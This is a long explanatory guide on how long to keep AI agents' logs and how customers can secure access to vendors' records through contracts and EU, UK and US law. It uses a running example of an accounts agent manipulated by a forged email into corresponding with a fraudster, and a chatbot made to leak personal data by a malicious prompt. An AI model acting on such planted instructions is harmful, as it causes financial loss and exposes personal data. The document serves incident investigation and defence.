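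CoSAI works through a similar case, in which a malicious prompt makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such prompts, the cloud provider for isolating one customer's systems from another's, and the application's developer for the chatbot's safeguards and access controls. The organisation using the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and deciding which data the chatbot may access. CoSAI expects that, without such a division, the model provider would blame the configuration, the cloud provider its customer, and the developer the model's limits.

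With this division, an investigator knows whom to ask about each safeguard, but still needs the logs to find out which one failed. In the example, none of the companies is obliged to share its logs. For an agent provider, CoSAI's sample list of evidence to require from vendors contains documents about the agent's behaviour and override controls, and a SOC 2 report, which is an independent auditor's assessment of a company's controls. The list does not include the customer's logs, so a vendor could supply everything on it and still be unable to show what the accounts assistant did at 10:14.

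People outside the supply chain may not care how the companies divided the work. CoSAI cites a case in which Air Canada had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) similarly introduces an "Agent Owner" who is accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. It acknowledges that agents raise accountability questions that the AI Controls Matrix does not currently cover. A customer that accepts the Agent Owner role without a right to the suppliers' records would have to answer for actions it cannot investigate.

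### How the division fails in practice

Customers often fail to do their own part. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (Graslie, 2026) describes several examples from Microsoft 365. Microsoft's records depend on five separate groups of settings, each with its own portal and permissions, but many security teams assume that they receive all the records because the main audit log is on.

A common fault is that nobody connects a log to the customer's security-monitoring system. Microsoft's sign-in records, for example, reach that system only if someone configures their export. In the invoice case, investigators without that export might be unable to check whether an attacker had signed in as m.okafor before the agent received its request.

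A missing category of records in an export is harder to notice. Microsoft delivers audit records in several feeds, and the customer's software must subscribe to each one. Copilot's records arrive in the Audit.General feed, along with those from Teams and Power Platform (Microsoft's tools for building business applications). If the subscription to that feed lapses, these records stop without warning. Email records keep arriving because Exchange has its own feed, so the system appears to be working. An investigator could then find the email to the fraudster, see no Copilot activity and wrongly conclude that m.okafor had sent it by hand.

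Even a working connection may carry only part of the log. Graslie says that OfficeActivity, a table many security teams search, contains by default about 40% of the activity in Microsoft's main audit log. Nothing in the table indicates that the rest is missing. Graslie works for Sysdig, a security vendor, and coverage likely varies with the Microsoft products a company uses, so a customer should measure its own.

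Sometimes the customer has not bought the log at all, as with the Commerce Department before the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion. Access to logs still depends on the licence, and Graslie lists the requirements for 11 log tables. A customer that moves some employees to a cheaper licence should check which records it will lose, particularly if those employees use agents.

General security standards do not fully close these gaps. The Center for Internet Security publishes a widely used set of safeguards. The accompanying Controls Assessment Specification's *Collect Service Provider Logs* covers collecting vendors' logs only "where supported". The safeguard also belongs to the most demanding of the Center's three levels, so a smaller company could follow the standard at its own level without collecting vendors' logs.

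The five groups of settings in Microsoft 365 may belong to different teams, so one named person should be responsible for checking that every expected category arrives. That person can set an alert for any category that produces no entries on a normal working day. If the Copilot feed has stopped, the customer can still search for the missing entries in Purview, but only until they expire.

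## Choosing how long to keep the logs

The retention period, which is how long a record lasts before deletion, has to allow for the time it takes someone to notice a problem and act on it. A workable minimum is:

retention period = time to discovery + time to order preservation + margin

The time to discovery runs from the agent's action until someone realises something went wrong. Ordering preservation means telling everyone who holds a copy of the records to stop deleting them, which can take days if lawyers and several companies are involved. The margin covers earlier events that turn out to matter, such as a change to the agent's instructions two weeks before the incident.

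### How long incidents go unnoticed

The best figures come from ordinary computer intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Some intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Kutscher warns that logs kept for the standard 90 days would not show how such intruders got in.

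The 14-day median is a poor basis for a customer's retention period, because about half of intrusions took longer to find. The figure also includes ransomware, which victims tend to notice quickly because attackers demand payment. The North Korean workers are probably a closer comparison for a hijacked agent. They use accounts their employer gave them, so their access looks normal, as the accounts assistant's would.

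Mandiant links the rise in the median to intruders who stay hidden longer, often in equipment, such as routers, that lacks standard monitoring. An agent that logs little may also take longer to attract attention, which is a reason to keep the records it does produce for longer.

Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for incidents involving AI agents. As Ezell and colleagues point out, AI incident databases are voluntary and rely largely on public information, and companies rarely publish the date a mistake began. Mandiant's figures are not a substitute, since Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and systemic failures.

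Until better data exists, a customer can estimate its time to discovery by asking who would notice a mistake, and when. A supplier might chase an unpaid bill after six weeks, the accounts department might reconcile payments every quarter, and an auditor might look once a year. The estimate should use the slowest check that could realistically be the first to reveal the problem.

### The invoice email under three retention periods

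Suppose the accounts assistant emails the fraudster about invoice 4471 on day 0. The fraudster replies with new bank details, and the company pays. On day 45 the real supplier asks where its money is. The company spends five days working out what happened and whom to contact, then orders the logs preserved on day 50. With a 30-day margin, the minimum retention period is 45 + 5 + 30 = 80 days.

The table shows what would happen to the record of the email. The last column is for a customer who has exported the log every day since before the incident, to storage that keeps it for a year.

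| Vendor keeps logs for | Day 45, discovery | Day 50, preservation order | Latest discovery that leaves five days to act | With daily export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | The record expired 15 days ago | Too late | Day 25 | The customer's copy lasts until day 365 |
| 180 days | Available | Available, with 130 days left | Day 175 | The customer also has its own copy until day 365 |
| One year | Available | Available, with 315 days left | Day 360 | The customer has a second copy to compare |

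By waiting five days, the company also loses records from the 30-day store. On day 45, the day of discovery, the store still holds everything since day 15, but by day 50 it holds only records since day 20. If the agent sent the fraudster a second email on day 17, the company could have saved that record on day 45, but it is gone by day 50. A preservation order stops future deletions but cannot restore records that have already been deleted.

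Exporting the log helps only if the destination keeps it long enough. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* warns that tables in its log store keep data for only 30 days by default, so a customer who leaves that default in place would find nothing when trying to reconstruct an agent compromise from three months earlier. Tech Jacks Solutions' *IT Log and Record Retention Requirements* describes a similar failure at a healthcare organisation, which was relying on the 90-day history in AWS CloudTrail when it learned that an attack had begun four months earlier.

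By the same sum, an incident that takes 122 days to discover needs 122 + 5 + 30 = 157 days of logs, so a 180-day store is enough. But 122 days is also a median, and with the same allowances a 180-day store covers only incidents discovered by day 145. An incident that takes 400 days to discover needs 435 days of logs, which is more than a year. About six months is therefore a sensible minimum for agents that can do serious harm, with some records kept well beyond a year.

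### How much storage this takes

Text is cheap to store. If a customer runs 5,000 agent sessions a day and each produces 400 kilobytes of records, the log grows by about 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year. A year of logs would fit on an ordinary laptop drive and cost at most tens of dollars a month to keep in basic cloud file storage. Putting the logs into security-monitoring software often costs far more because many suppliers charge for each gigabyte loaded.

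The storage estimate depends heavily on what each record contains. Storing the complete model input at every step repeats a lot of text, because each input includes the conversation so far. Suppose a session has 20 steps and the input averages 200 kilobytes. The inputs alone take up 4 megabytes per session, so at 5,000 sessions a day the log grows by 20 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year. Storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces went into each input would remove most of the repetition.

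Metadata, such as times, identifiers and tool names, takes up much less space. At 20 kilobytes a session, it comes to 100 megabytes a day, or less than 40 gigabytes a year. The cost of keeping it for several years will hardly matter to most customers.

### Legal and sector minimums

Of the minimums below, only the one in the EU's AI Act was written for AI. It covers high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that emails suppliers about invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

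Article 19 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs that its system generates automatically (reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Article 26(6) gives a similar duty to the deployer, usually the customer (European Commission, *Article 26*). Each must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, requires something different.

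Both articles require a company to keep only the logs under its control, and for a hosted agent this limit is their most important part. If the vendor holds every transcript, the customer may have almost no logs to keep, and Article 26(6) does not entitle the customer to a copy.

A customer can also become the provider, as may happen when it uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants. The original vendor then normally has to cooperate and supply information, but the amended Article 25 (EUR-Lex) exempts a vendor that clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In that case, the Act may not require anyone to keep the logs on the vendor's servers.

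None of these duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendments moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

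US federal agencies have moved towards shorter periods. A 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, required them to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023 deadline for reaching the memorandum's top level of logging. OMB Director Russell Vought rescinded the memorandum in May 2026, saying that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had not been feasible or cost-effective for most agencies.

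The replacement, M-26-14, sets a minimum of six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable logs, but its scoring scale is looser. Agencies must reach the "Advanced" level within 320 days of receiving CISA's technical guidance, and that level requires only three months of searchable logs. Only the level above requires the full six months. A vendor that claims to meet "Advanced" may therefore fall short of the stated minimum.

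Payment-card rules are more settled. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires audit logs to be kept for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available (requirement 10.5.1, quoted in WithPCI's *Retain audit log history for at least 12 months*). AWS's *Centralize and protect logs against tampering* covers both retention and protection against unauthorised changes and deletion, since a year of logs is of little use if an intruder can erase them.

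The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires organisations to keep documentation, such as policies and records of required actions, for six years. It also requires them to record and examine activity in systems that hold health data, but sets no separate retention period for those logs. HIPAA is often said to require six years of logs, and some organisations keep them that long to be safe.

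According to the National Law Review, New York's final rules for financial companies required them to keep records needed to reconstruct material transactions for five years, and audit trails used to detect and respond to security events for three. The state has since amended the rules, so a company should check the current text. Planning to keep both for five years would avoid the risk of deleting either too early.

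| Rule | Who has to follow it | Minimum | Does it cover agent transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Six months, for logs under their control; not yet in force | It covers automatically generated logs and does not mention transcripts |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | The same | The same |
| PCI DSS 10.5.1 | Organisations that handle payment-card data | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available | Mainly access and security events |
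| HIPAA Security Rule | US health providers, insurers and their contractors | Six years for documentation; none stated for logs | Not specifically |
| M-26-14 | US federal agencies, including systems run for them; national security systems are exempt | Six months searchable, one year retrievable | Security events; separate government records rules may cover transcripts |
| New York financial rules | Banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the state's financial regulator | Five years for transaction records; at least three for security audit trails | Possibly, if a transcript is needed to reconstruct a transaction |
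| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities brokers and dealers | Three years for business communications; six for some core records, such as ledgers | The agent's messages to clients, very likely; its exchanges with staff are less clear |

Most of these rules cover security events, so a company could comply with them and still delete the transcript that would explain an agent's mistake. An AI agent that handles accounts at an ordinary manufacturer may fall under none of them, leaving the customer to set its own retention period.

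### The case for deleting logs

Keeping all logs indefinitely would make investigations easier, but the records can harm the customer and the people mentioned in them. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. The chance that logs might be useful one day is a weak justification for keeping employees' requests and other people's emails for six years. A written calculation like the one above is a much better justification because it shows why the company needs 180 days of logs rather than 2,000.

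Keeping a transcript longer gives someone more time to steal it. A copy of an email may also remain in the transcript, under different access controls, long after an employee deleted the original.

Opponents in a lawsuit can also demand logs, and the case may affect customers who aren't part of it. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright claim against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The obligation to keep new data lasted until late September. The order did not affect developers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their data.

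Zero data retention addresses all three concerns most completely. The vendor does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, except in cases it specifies, which may include suspected misuse or legal demands. This leaves very little for a thief or a court to obtain from the vendor, but also very little for an investigator to examine. In the invoice case, the company would still have the mail server's entry for the message and might find the forged email in the mailbox. But unless it had kept its own transcript, it would have no record of what the agent had searched for or which documents it had read.

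A customer that runs its own harness can save each prompt and response before the vendor discards them, so it gets most of the privacy benefit of zero data retention without losing the evidence. If the vendor runs the harness, zero data retention may remove the only transcript. Zero data retention may suit an agent that only summarises public documents, but it is a bad choice for an agent that can make payments or delete files unless the customer has a full record of its own.

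### Keeping some records longer than others

A customer can set more than one retention period. M-26-14 distinguishes searchable logs, which staff can use immediately, from retrievable logs, which need a step first, such as being moved out of an archive. According to Help Net Security, CISA's guidance adds a third category, immutable records, for material that may serve as evidence. The guidance also warns against keeping the only lasting copy in a security-monitoring tool, because the tool may discard details when it loads the data.

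Those categories concern how quickly and safely a customer can use a record. For agents, it makes sense to separate records by sensitivity as well, and to keep metadata longer than content. The periods below are suggestions based on the retention rule, and any longer legal minimum overrides them.

| Records | Searchable | Deleted after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata: user, agent, versions, times, tool names, approvals, file hashes, and the recipient or amount of each transaction | Six months | 18 months | Covers a discovery time of about 400 days |
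| Content: prompts, retrieved documents, tool inputs and results | Three months | Six months, or one year for agents that can move money or delete data | Covers a discovery time of 122 days; the longer period allows for many annual checks |
| Complete model inputs and any reasoning text | Not necessary | Three months | Covers the invoice example; very large, and much of it repeats the content |
| Anything under a hold | As the investigation needs | When the matter closes | Evidence |

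The first row includes recipients and amounts, even though they come from the tool inputs. After a year, an investigator with only metadata could still list every message the accounts assistant had sent to the fraudster's address and the employee who started each session. They could no longer read the forged email in the transcript or test why the agent trusted it. A customer that expects to do either after a year has to keep the content longer and accept the added privacy risk.

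A short retention period is safe only if the customer can quickly stop selected records from being deleted. This is often called a legal hold. It should begin when someone reasonably suspects a problem, because the records may be deleted while the customer waits for proof. US federal courts expect a party to preserve relevant electronic records once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, and they can penalise a party that lets those records expire.

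In the invoice case, the employee who took the supplier's call on day 45 could have reported it to a security team with authority to impose a two-week hold immediately. Lawyers could then have confirmed, narrowed or lifted the hold before it expired. That would have cut the time taken to order preservation from five days to a few hours and saved the record of the second email, even in the 30-day store.

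The first hold on deletion should be broad. For the accounts assistant, it would cover all sessions since the start of the available log, m.okafor's sign-in records, the mailbox, the mail server's log and every version of the agent's instructions. The customer also has to send the vendor a written request, because a hold on the customer's own storage doesn't stop deletions elsewhere. If the vendor uses another company's model, the request should ask the vendor to pass the instruction on to that company, with session identifiers and times so it can find the right records.

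Each hold should have an owner who reviews it on a fixed date. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse an erasure request where it needs the data for a legal claim, but that reason no longer applies once the claim is over. A forgotten hold can leave years of transcripts in storage, exposing the customer to the risks its deletion schedule was meant to limit.

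## Putting access rights into the contract

A vendor has to honor a customer's request to preserve an agent's logs only if a law or contract requires it. Most business customers already have a data-processing agreement, which governs how the vendor handles personal data on their behalf and deals with access to the vendor's records. The standard versions offer audits, certificates and warnings of security breaches. None of the six vendors discussed below mentions agent logs in its audit or incident clauses, so a customer that wants access to those logs has to negotiate for it.

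### What the GDPR requires

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract whenever one company (the processor) handles personal data for an organisation that decides why and how to use it (the controller). With a hosted agent, the vendor is usually the processor and the customer is the controller.

Article 28(3)(h) requires the processor to give the controller all the information necessary to demonstrate compliance with Article 28. The processor must also allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints.

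Article 28(3)(f) requires the processor to help the controller meet its duties on security and breach notification, as far as the nature of the work and the information available to the processor allow. Under Article 33, the processor must report a personal-data breach to the controller without undue delay. The controller then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, which leaves little time to obtain and read a vendor's records.

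These rights concern the vendor's compliance with data-protection rules, so they do not add up to a general right to agent logs. An auditor could ask whether the vendor limited its staff's access to prompts or deleted the prompts on time. But the vendor could fully comply with Article 28 without explaining why the accounts assistant chose one address over another, because that question is about the agent's performance.

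The GDPR also covers only personal data. If an agent wrongly changes the stock level of a machine part, the log entry may contain no personal data beyond the name of the employee who started the session. The transcript of the invoice request contains more, including m.okafor's prompt and the supplier's emails. The customer can reasonably argue that the vendor holds this text on its behalf and must hand it over when told to. That argument is much weaker for the system prompt version or filter settings, which describe the vendor's software.

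Individuals have a separate right of access to their own data, which can extend to logs. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against a Finnish bank, Pankki S, that a person could learn when and why staff had looked up their data. The right belongs to the person the data is about, so a company can't use it to investigate its own agent.

When several companies build an agent, the customer should at least be able to find out who holds the records. The EDPB, the board of EU data-protection regulators, concluded in a 2024 opinion that controllers should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor (a supplier that handles the data for the vendor). The customer doesn't have to collect every contract in the chain. According to Mondaq's *Notable developments in the interpretation of key GDPR concepts*, the opinion lets a controller rely on information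 from its processor but calls for deeper checks where the risk to individuals is higher.

### How the vendors' agreements compare

The table compares OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), Salesforce's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* and the April 2025 edition of Microsoft's agreement. These are standard terms, and a large customer may have negotiated better ones.

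| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Salesforce | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | The customer or someone acting for it | The customer or its auditor | An independent, accredited audit firm | The customer or an auditor that is not a competitor | The customer or an independent auditor, if privacy law requires an audit |
| How often | Once a year | Once in 12 months, unless there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires more | No limit stated; the parties agree the timing | Once a year, with three weeks' notice; less in an emergency | No limit stated; the parties agree the date |
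| Who pays | The customer | The customer; it need not cover Anthropic's costs if law requires the audit or a security breach prompted it | The customer, including for Microsoft's time | The customer, at an agreed rate | The customer pays its auditor; Google may add a fee |
| Can a third-party report stand in? | Yes, a summary, where the law permits | Anthropic supplies reports, but no term lets them replace an audit | Yes, unless reports and documents cannot reasonably meet the customer's legal audit needs | Yes, unless it is insufficient, an incident has occurred or law requires an audit | Yes, unless privacy law requires an audit |
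| After an incident | Notice without undue delay; reasonable help with legal duties | Notice within 48 hours; cooperation with the customer's investigation | Prompt notice; an investigation and "detailed information" | Notice without undue delay; reasonable efforts to find the cause | Prompt notice, with the resources affected and the steps taken |
| Are logs named? | No | Yes, Anthropic's own security logs, but with no right for customers to see them | Not in the audit or incident clauses | Not in the audit or incident clauses | Only as an optional tool for the customer |

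Salesforce's terms are the most useful after an incident, because a notice from Salesforce entitles the customer to an on-site audit. The audit covers only facilities that Salesforce and its affiliates run, so it would not cover another company's model. The customer must also give three weeks' notice, and the evidence can be deleted before the audit starts. If the invoice company discovered the fraud on day 45 and gave notice that day, the audit would start on day 66, when a 60-day log would no longer contain the record of the email. Salesforce promises only good-faith efforts to start sooner in an emergency.

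Anthropic's terms allow the customer to use audit results only to meet regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic has complied with the agreement. A customer whose audit revealed a fault in the harness would need legal advice before relying on that finding in a claim for lost money.

Microsoft's audit clause leaves more room for negotiation. Before an audit, the two sides must agree on its scope and "evidence requirements", and the customer could ask for particular agent records then. But the customer would have to pay an accredited firm and reimburse Microsoft for its staff's time, which is hard to justify for one misdirected email.

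The most restrictive clause is in AWS's (2025) agreement for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud in the EU. The customer exercises its audit right by instructing AWS to carry out the audit that AWS already commissions every year. The customer can ask for something different and may end the contract if AWS refuses. But it still wouldn't get the missing log, and it would have only 90 days to retrieve everything else.

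A customer also has to check which agreement covers the product it uses:

- OpenAI applies a narrower clause to some services. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum*, the customer needs reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance before it can use its audit rights.
- A customer that uses Claude through another company's platform is bound by that platform's terms, according to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*
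- Microsoft's agreement does not cover Web IQ, a set of tools that let AI applications search the web, according to SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy. An agent that uses Web IQ may therefore send data outside the agreement in the middle of a task.

A customer's rights also depend on when it bought or last renewed its subscription, because Microsoft fixes the terms at that point. Microsoft released the latest edition of the terms in November 2026. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that an earlier change that year cut the minimum notice of new sub-processors for AI functions from six months to 30 days. Customers can keep a new AI sub-processor switched off until at least six months after the notice. They should use that time to find out what the sub-processor logs and whether Microsoft can obtain those logs for them.

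### When an agent's mistake is not a "security incident"

The incident clauses are less helpful than they look when a customer applies them to an agent. In the invoice case, the agent acted on a forged email using its usual credentials, and nobody broke into the vendor's systems.

Anthropic, AWS and Google all define an incident as a breach of their own security. If someone tricked a customer's agent with a forged email, each could plausibly argue that its security had not been breached and that it therefore owed the customer no notice, information or cooperation. OpenAI and Microsoft refer to "a breach of security" without specifying whose, which gives the customer a better argument, but the customer would still have to show that tricking an agent this way counts as a breach of security.

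Salesforce defines an incident to include any accidental or unlawful disclosure of customer data that it processes, even without a breach of security. However, it excludes incidents caused by the customer or its users, and m.okafor had clicked to approve the email. The vendor's log would help show whether the approval screen had hidden the address, but the customer might not be entitled to that log without first proving that m.okafor was not the cause.

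Even when a clause applies, the vendor usually chooses what to disclose. AWS promises the information it is "able to disclose", subject to confidentiality. Anthropic's promise to cooperate with the customer's investigation is stronger and could reasonably be read to include transcripts, although the agreement does not say so. A customer should have "cooperation" defined before signing.

Similar problems arise when the contract ends. Anthropic will return a copy of the customer's data if the customer asks within 30 days, but it defines that data as information submitted through its services by or for the customer. AWS's definition covers personal data the customer uploaded. A tool-call record written by the vendor's harness fits neither definition well. OpenAI's definition covers all personal data it processes for the customer, which would include more of a transcript but leave out entries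 without personal data.

### What a SOC 2 report can show

Vendors often answer audit requests with a SOC 2 report on their controls, meaning the procedures and technical measures they use to manage risk. An independent accounting firm writes the report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately).

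A Type I report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months. The Type II report contains a description of the system, the auditor's opinion, and the tests and their results, including any failures.

For logging, the control might be "the company records staff access to production systems and reviews alerts daily". The auditor could inspect the settings, interview the security team and examine the alerts from a sample of days. If the results are good, the customer has independent evidence that the vendor logs competently, which is useful, particularly before signing a contract.

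The report cannot show what one agent did on one day because the auditor tests controls, not individual sessions. Even if an auditor checked 40 random sessions from a year at a service that runs 5,000 a day, the sample would be drawn from about 1.8 million sessions, and the chance that it included the invoice session would be about 1 in 46,000. The sample would not reliably reveal a rare fault either. If the harness lost records from 1% of sessions, the chance that all 40 sampled sessions were intact would be 0.99^40, or about 67%.

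An audit report also covers only a fixed period, so a report for the year to September does not cover an email sent the following November. Vendors often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that their controls have not changed, but the letter comes from the vendor's management, not the auditor.

Customers may also receive less than the full report. OpenAI's *Security Measures* promises "summary details" of its yearly external audits on reasonable request. Readers must accept confidentiality terms on their company's behalf to open OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* on Salesforce's compliance site. An investigator should therefore check whether those terms allow them to quote the report to an insurer or a court.

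A customer with the full report should first check whether the system description includes the agent product, since it may leave out a new one. Salesforce's *Security, Privacy and Architecture* lists Agentforce among the services its audit documentation covers, and other vendors should be able to confirm coverage just as clearly. The report may also leave out the controls of the vendor's suppliers, including the company that runs the model. Another part of the report lists controls the auditor assumed the customer would operate, such as turning on logs and reviewing them.

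### Stronger rights in EU law

Some EU laws go further than the GDPR, but each applies only to certain organisations or situations.

Financial firms have the strongest position because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires their contracts with technology suppliers to contain certain terms. The act has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies. Under Article 30, every contract must oblige the supplier to help with incidents related to its service, either at no extra cost or at a price set in advance. It must also ensure that the firm can recover its data, personal or not, in an easily accessible format if the contract ends or the supplier becomes insolvent.

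If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also give the firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. These rights include copying relevant documents on site, and no other contract term may obstruct them. A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. An agent that approves payments could easily support such a function, while one that summarises meetings probably would not.

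A bank whose payment agent went wrong could argue much more convincingly than a non-financial company that its access right includes the relevant log, although DORA does not mention agent transcripts. A limit of one audit a year would conflict with that right, so a financial firm should ask for the vendor's financial-services terms instead of signing the standard agreement.

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, has a wider reach. It gives customers of cloud services the right to move to another provider or to their own systems. Hosted agents very probably count as cloud services, although services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of the rules. The provider must let the customer take its "exportable data", which the Act defines as input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service generates or helps to generate.

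This definition suits agent logs better than any vendor's own definition. It seems to cover prompts, responses, tool inputs and timestamps. It excludes trade secrets and data protected by intellectual property, so a vendor would probably withhold its system prompt and the model's raw reasoning. The contract must list every category of data the customer can export and every category of internal data the provider excludes to protect its trade secrets. The customer can then read those lists before an incident and object if transcripts are missing.

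The Data Act's right to retrieve data is designed for customers that are leaving a vendor. Notice can take up to two months, the move normally takes up to 30 days, and the customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve data. That is too slow for an investigation, and the Act does not require the vendor to keep the logs. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the Data Act and the GDPR, so customers should check the current text of each.

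The AI Act requires customers using high-risk systems to keep the logs that are "under their control", but this gives them no right to the vendor's logs, as the section on retention explained. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how customers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Once a contract requires the vendor to deliver the logs, they come under the customer's control, so the customer must keep them too.

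Under the new Product Liability Directive, if an injured person presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

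That presumption gives vendors a strong incentive to keep good logs, but only individuals can claim compensation. Their claims can cover death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used professionally. A company that paid a fraudster after its agent emailed the wrong address could not use the directive to recover the money or obtain the log.

If a customer substantially modifies an agent and supplies it to others, the directive may treat the customer as the manufacturer, so the customer could become the defendant. It would then have to defend the product with whatever evidence it had, and its contract would determine how much of the vendor's evidence it could get.

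| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can use it | What it could produce in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28 | In force | Any controller | Proof of compliance; possibly the parts of the transcript that contain personal data |
| DORA, Article 30 | In force | Financial firms | Help with the incident; access and audit if the function is critical or important |
| Data Act | In force; changes proposed | Customers of cloud services | Prompts, outputs and metadata, on switching provider |
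| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Starts December 2027 | Nobody; it is a duty to keep logs | Nothing from the vendor |
| Product Liability Directive | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Individuals who suffer harm | Nothing, because the loss is a company's |

### The UK and the United States

The UK kept the wording of Article 28(3)(h) when it left the EU, so British customers have the same right to information and audits, with the same limits. British financial regulators also expect banks and insurers to secure full access and audit rights when they outsource important functions. In England and Wales, a court can order a likely defendant to disclose documents before a claim begins. A customer could use this to obtain a vendor's log, but the customer would need to identify the documents and persuade the court that early disclosure would help to resolve the dispute fairly or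 save costs.

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 28. California comes closest, with privacy regulations that require a company's contract with a service provider to let the company take reasonable steps to check how the provider uses personal information. Examples in the regulations include audits and technical tests at least once a year. Like the GDPR, these regulations concern the handling of personal data.

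US customers have broader powers to obtain records once they sue. Federal court rules let each side demand relevant electronic records that the other possesses or controls, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. A party can also subpoena a company outside the lawsuit, such as the one that supplies a software vendor's AI model. One US court went as far as ordering OpenAI to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations.

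Litigation is a poor substitute for a contractual right of access because it is expensive, it damages the relationship with the vendor, and the log may expire before the case starts. If the contract sends disputes to arbitration, the customer may not be able to demand as many documents as in court.

### Vendors' objections and possible answers

Vendors have good reasons to resist open-ended access. On shared systems, an auditor might see other customers' prompts. Microsoft bars auditors from other customers' data, and Salesforce can change an audit's scope to protect it.

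This is a sound reason not to let an auditor browse the vendor's systems, but it does not justify refusing an extract. The vendor can filter its log by customer and session, remove any details about other customers and mark each removal. Anthropic states in its agreement that it logically separates customers' data and that each customer's data is "easily identifiable". If a vendor cannot extract one customer's records, it may not be separating customers' data adequately.

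Trade secrets are harder to handle because the material a vendor most wants to protect, such as its system prompt, filter rules and the model's raw reasoning, may explain the incident. An independent examiner could read this material under a confidentiality agreement and answer agreed questions, such as "Was the forged email in the model's input?" and "Did the stated reasoning mention the address on the invoice?" The customer would receive only the answers. Anthropic and Salesforce already accept outside auditors who sign confidentiality agreements, so this would extend an existing practice.

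An examiner's independence depends on the terms of the appointment. If the vendor chooses the examiner, selects the files and edits the report, the customer is still largely relying on the vendor's account of what happened. Both sides should agree on the examiner in advance, and the report should list everything the examiner requested but did not receive.

Cost is a fair objection to full audits. If 1,000 customers each sent a team for a week, the vendor would host about 20 audits at a time throughout the year. Several customers can share the cost by appointing one auditor for a pooled audit. Under the detailed DORA rules, financial firms may use pooled audits and third-party reports, but should not rely solely on those reports over time for critical or important functions.

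A pooled audit works well for questions that all the customers share, such as whether the harness records every tool call. It works much less well for one customer's incident, because the others would not want to pay for it or be entitled to read the transcript. A right to specified records is cheaper for incidents. Exporting one session should take a vendor's engineer hours at most, and the contract can set a fee in advance, as DORA permits for help with incidents.

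### A checklist of clauses

The terms below would fill most of the gaps in the standard agreements. The time limits are suggestions, based on the invoice example and the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach. A customer with little bargaining power may have to accept the fallback.

| Clause | What to ask for | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Any agent action outside the user's request or the agent's permissions, and any suspected manipulation of the agent, whether or not someone breached the vendor's security | The customer's reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duties below |
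| Named fields | A schedule listing the minimum fields for each session, including tool inputs and results, retrieved content, versions and approvals | A sample record attached to the contract, with notice before the vendor removes a field |
| Delivery time | Continuous export to the customer's storage; any missing records within 48 hours of a request | Records within five working days, in a format that software can read |
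| Preservation on request | The vendor stops deletion within 24 hours and passes the request to its suppliers | An export of the affected sessions before they expire |
| Notice of logging failures | Notice within 72 hours of discovering a gap, with the start and end times and the sessions affected | A status page that covers logging as well as the service itself |
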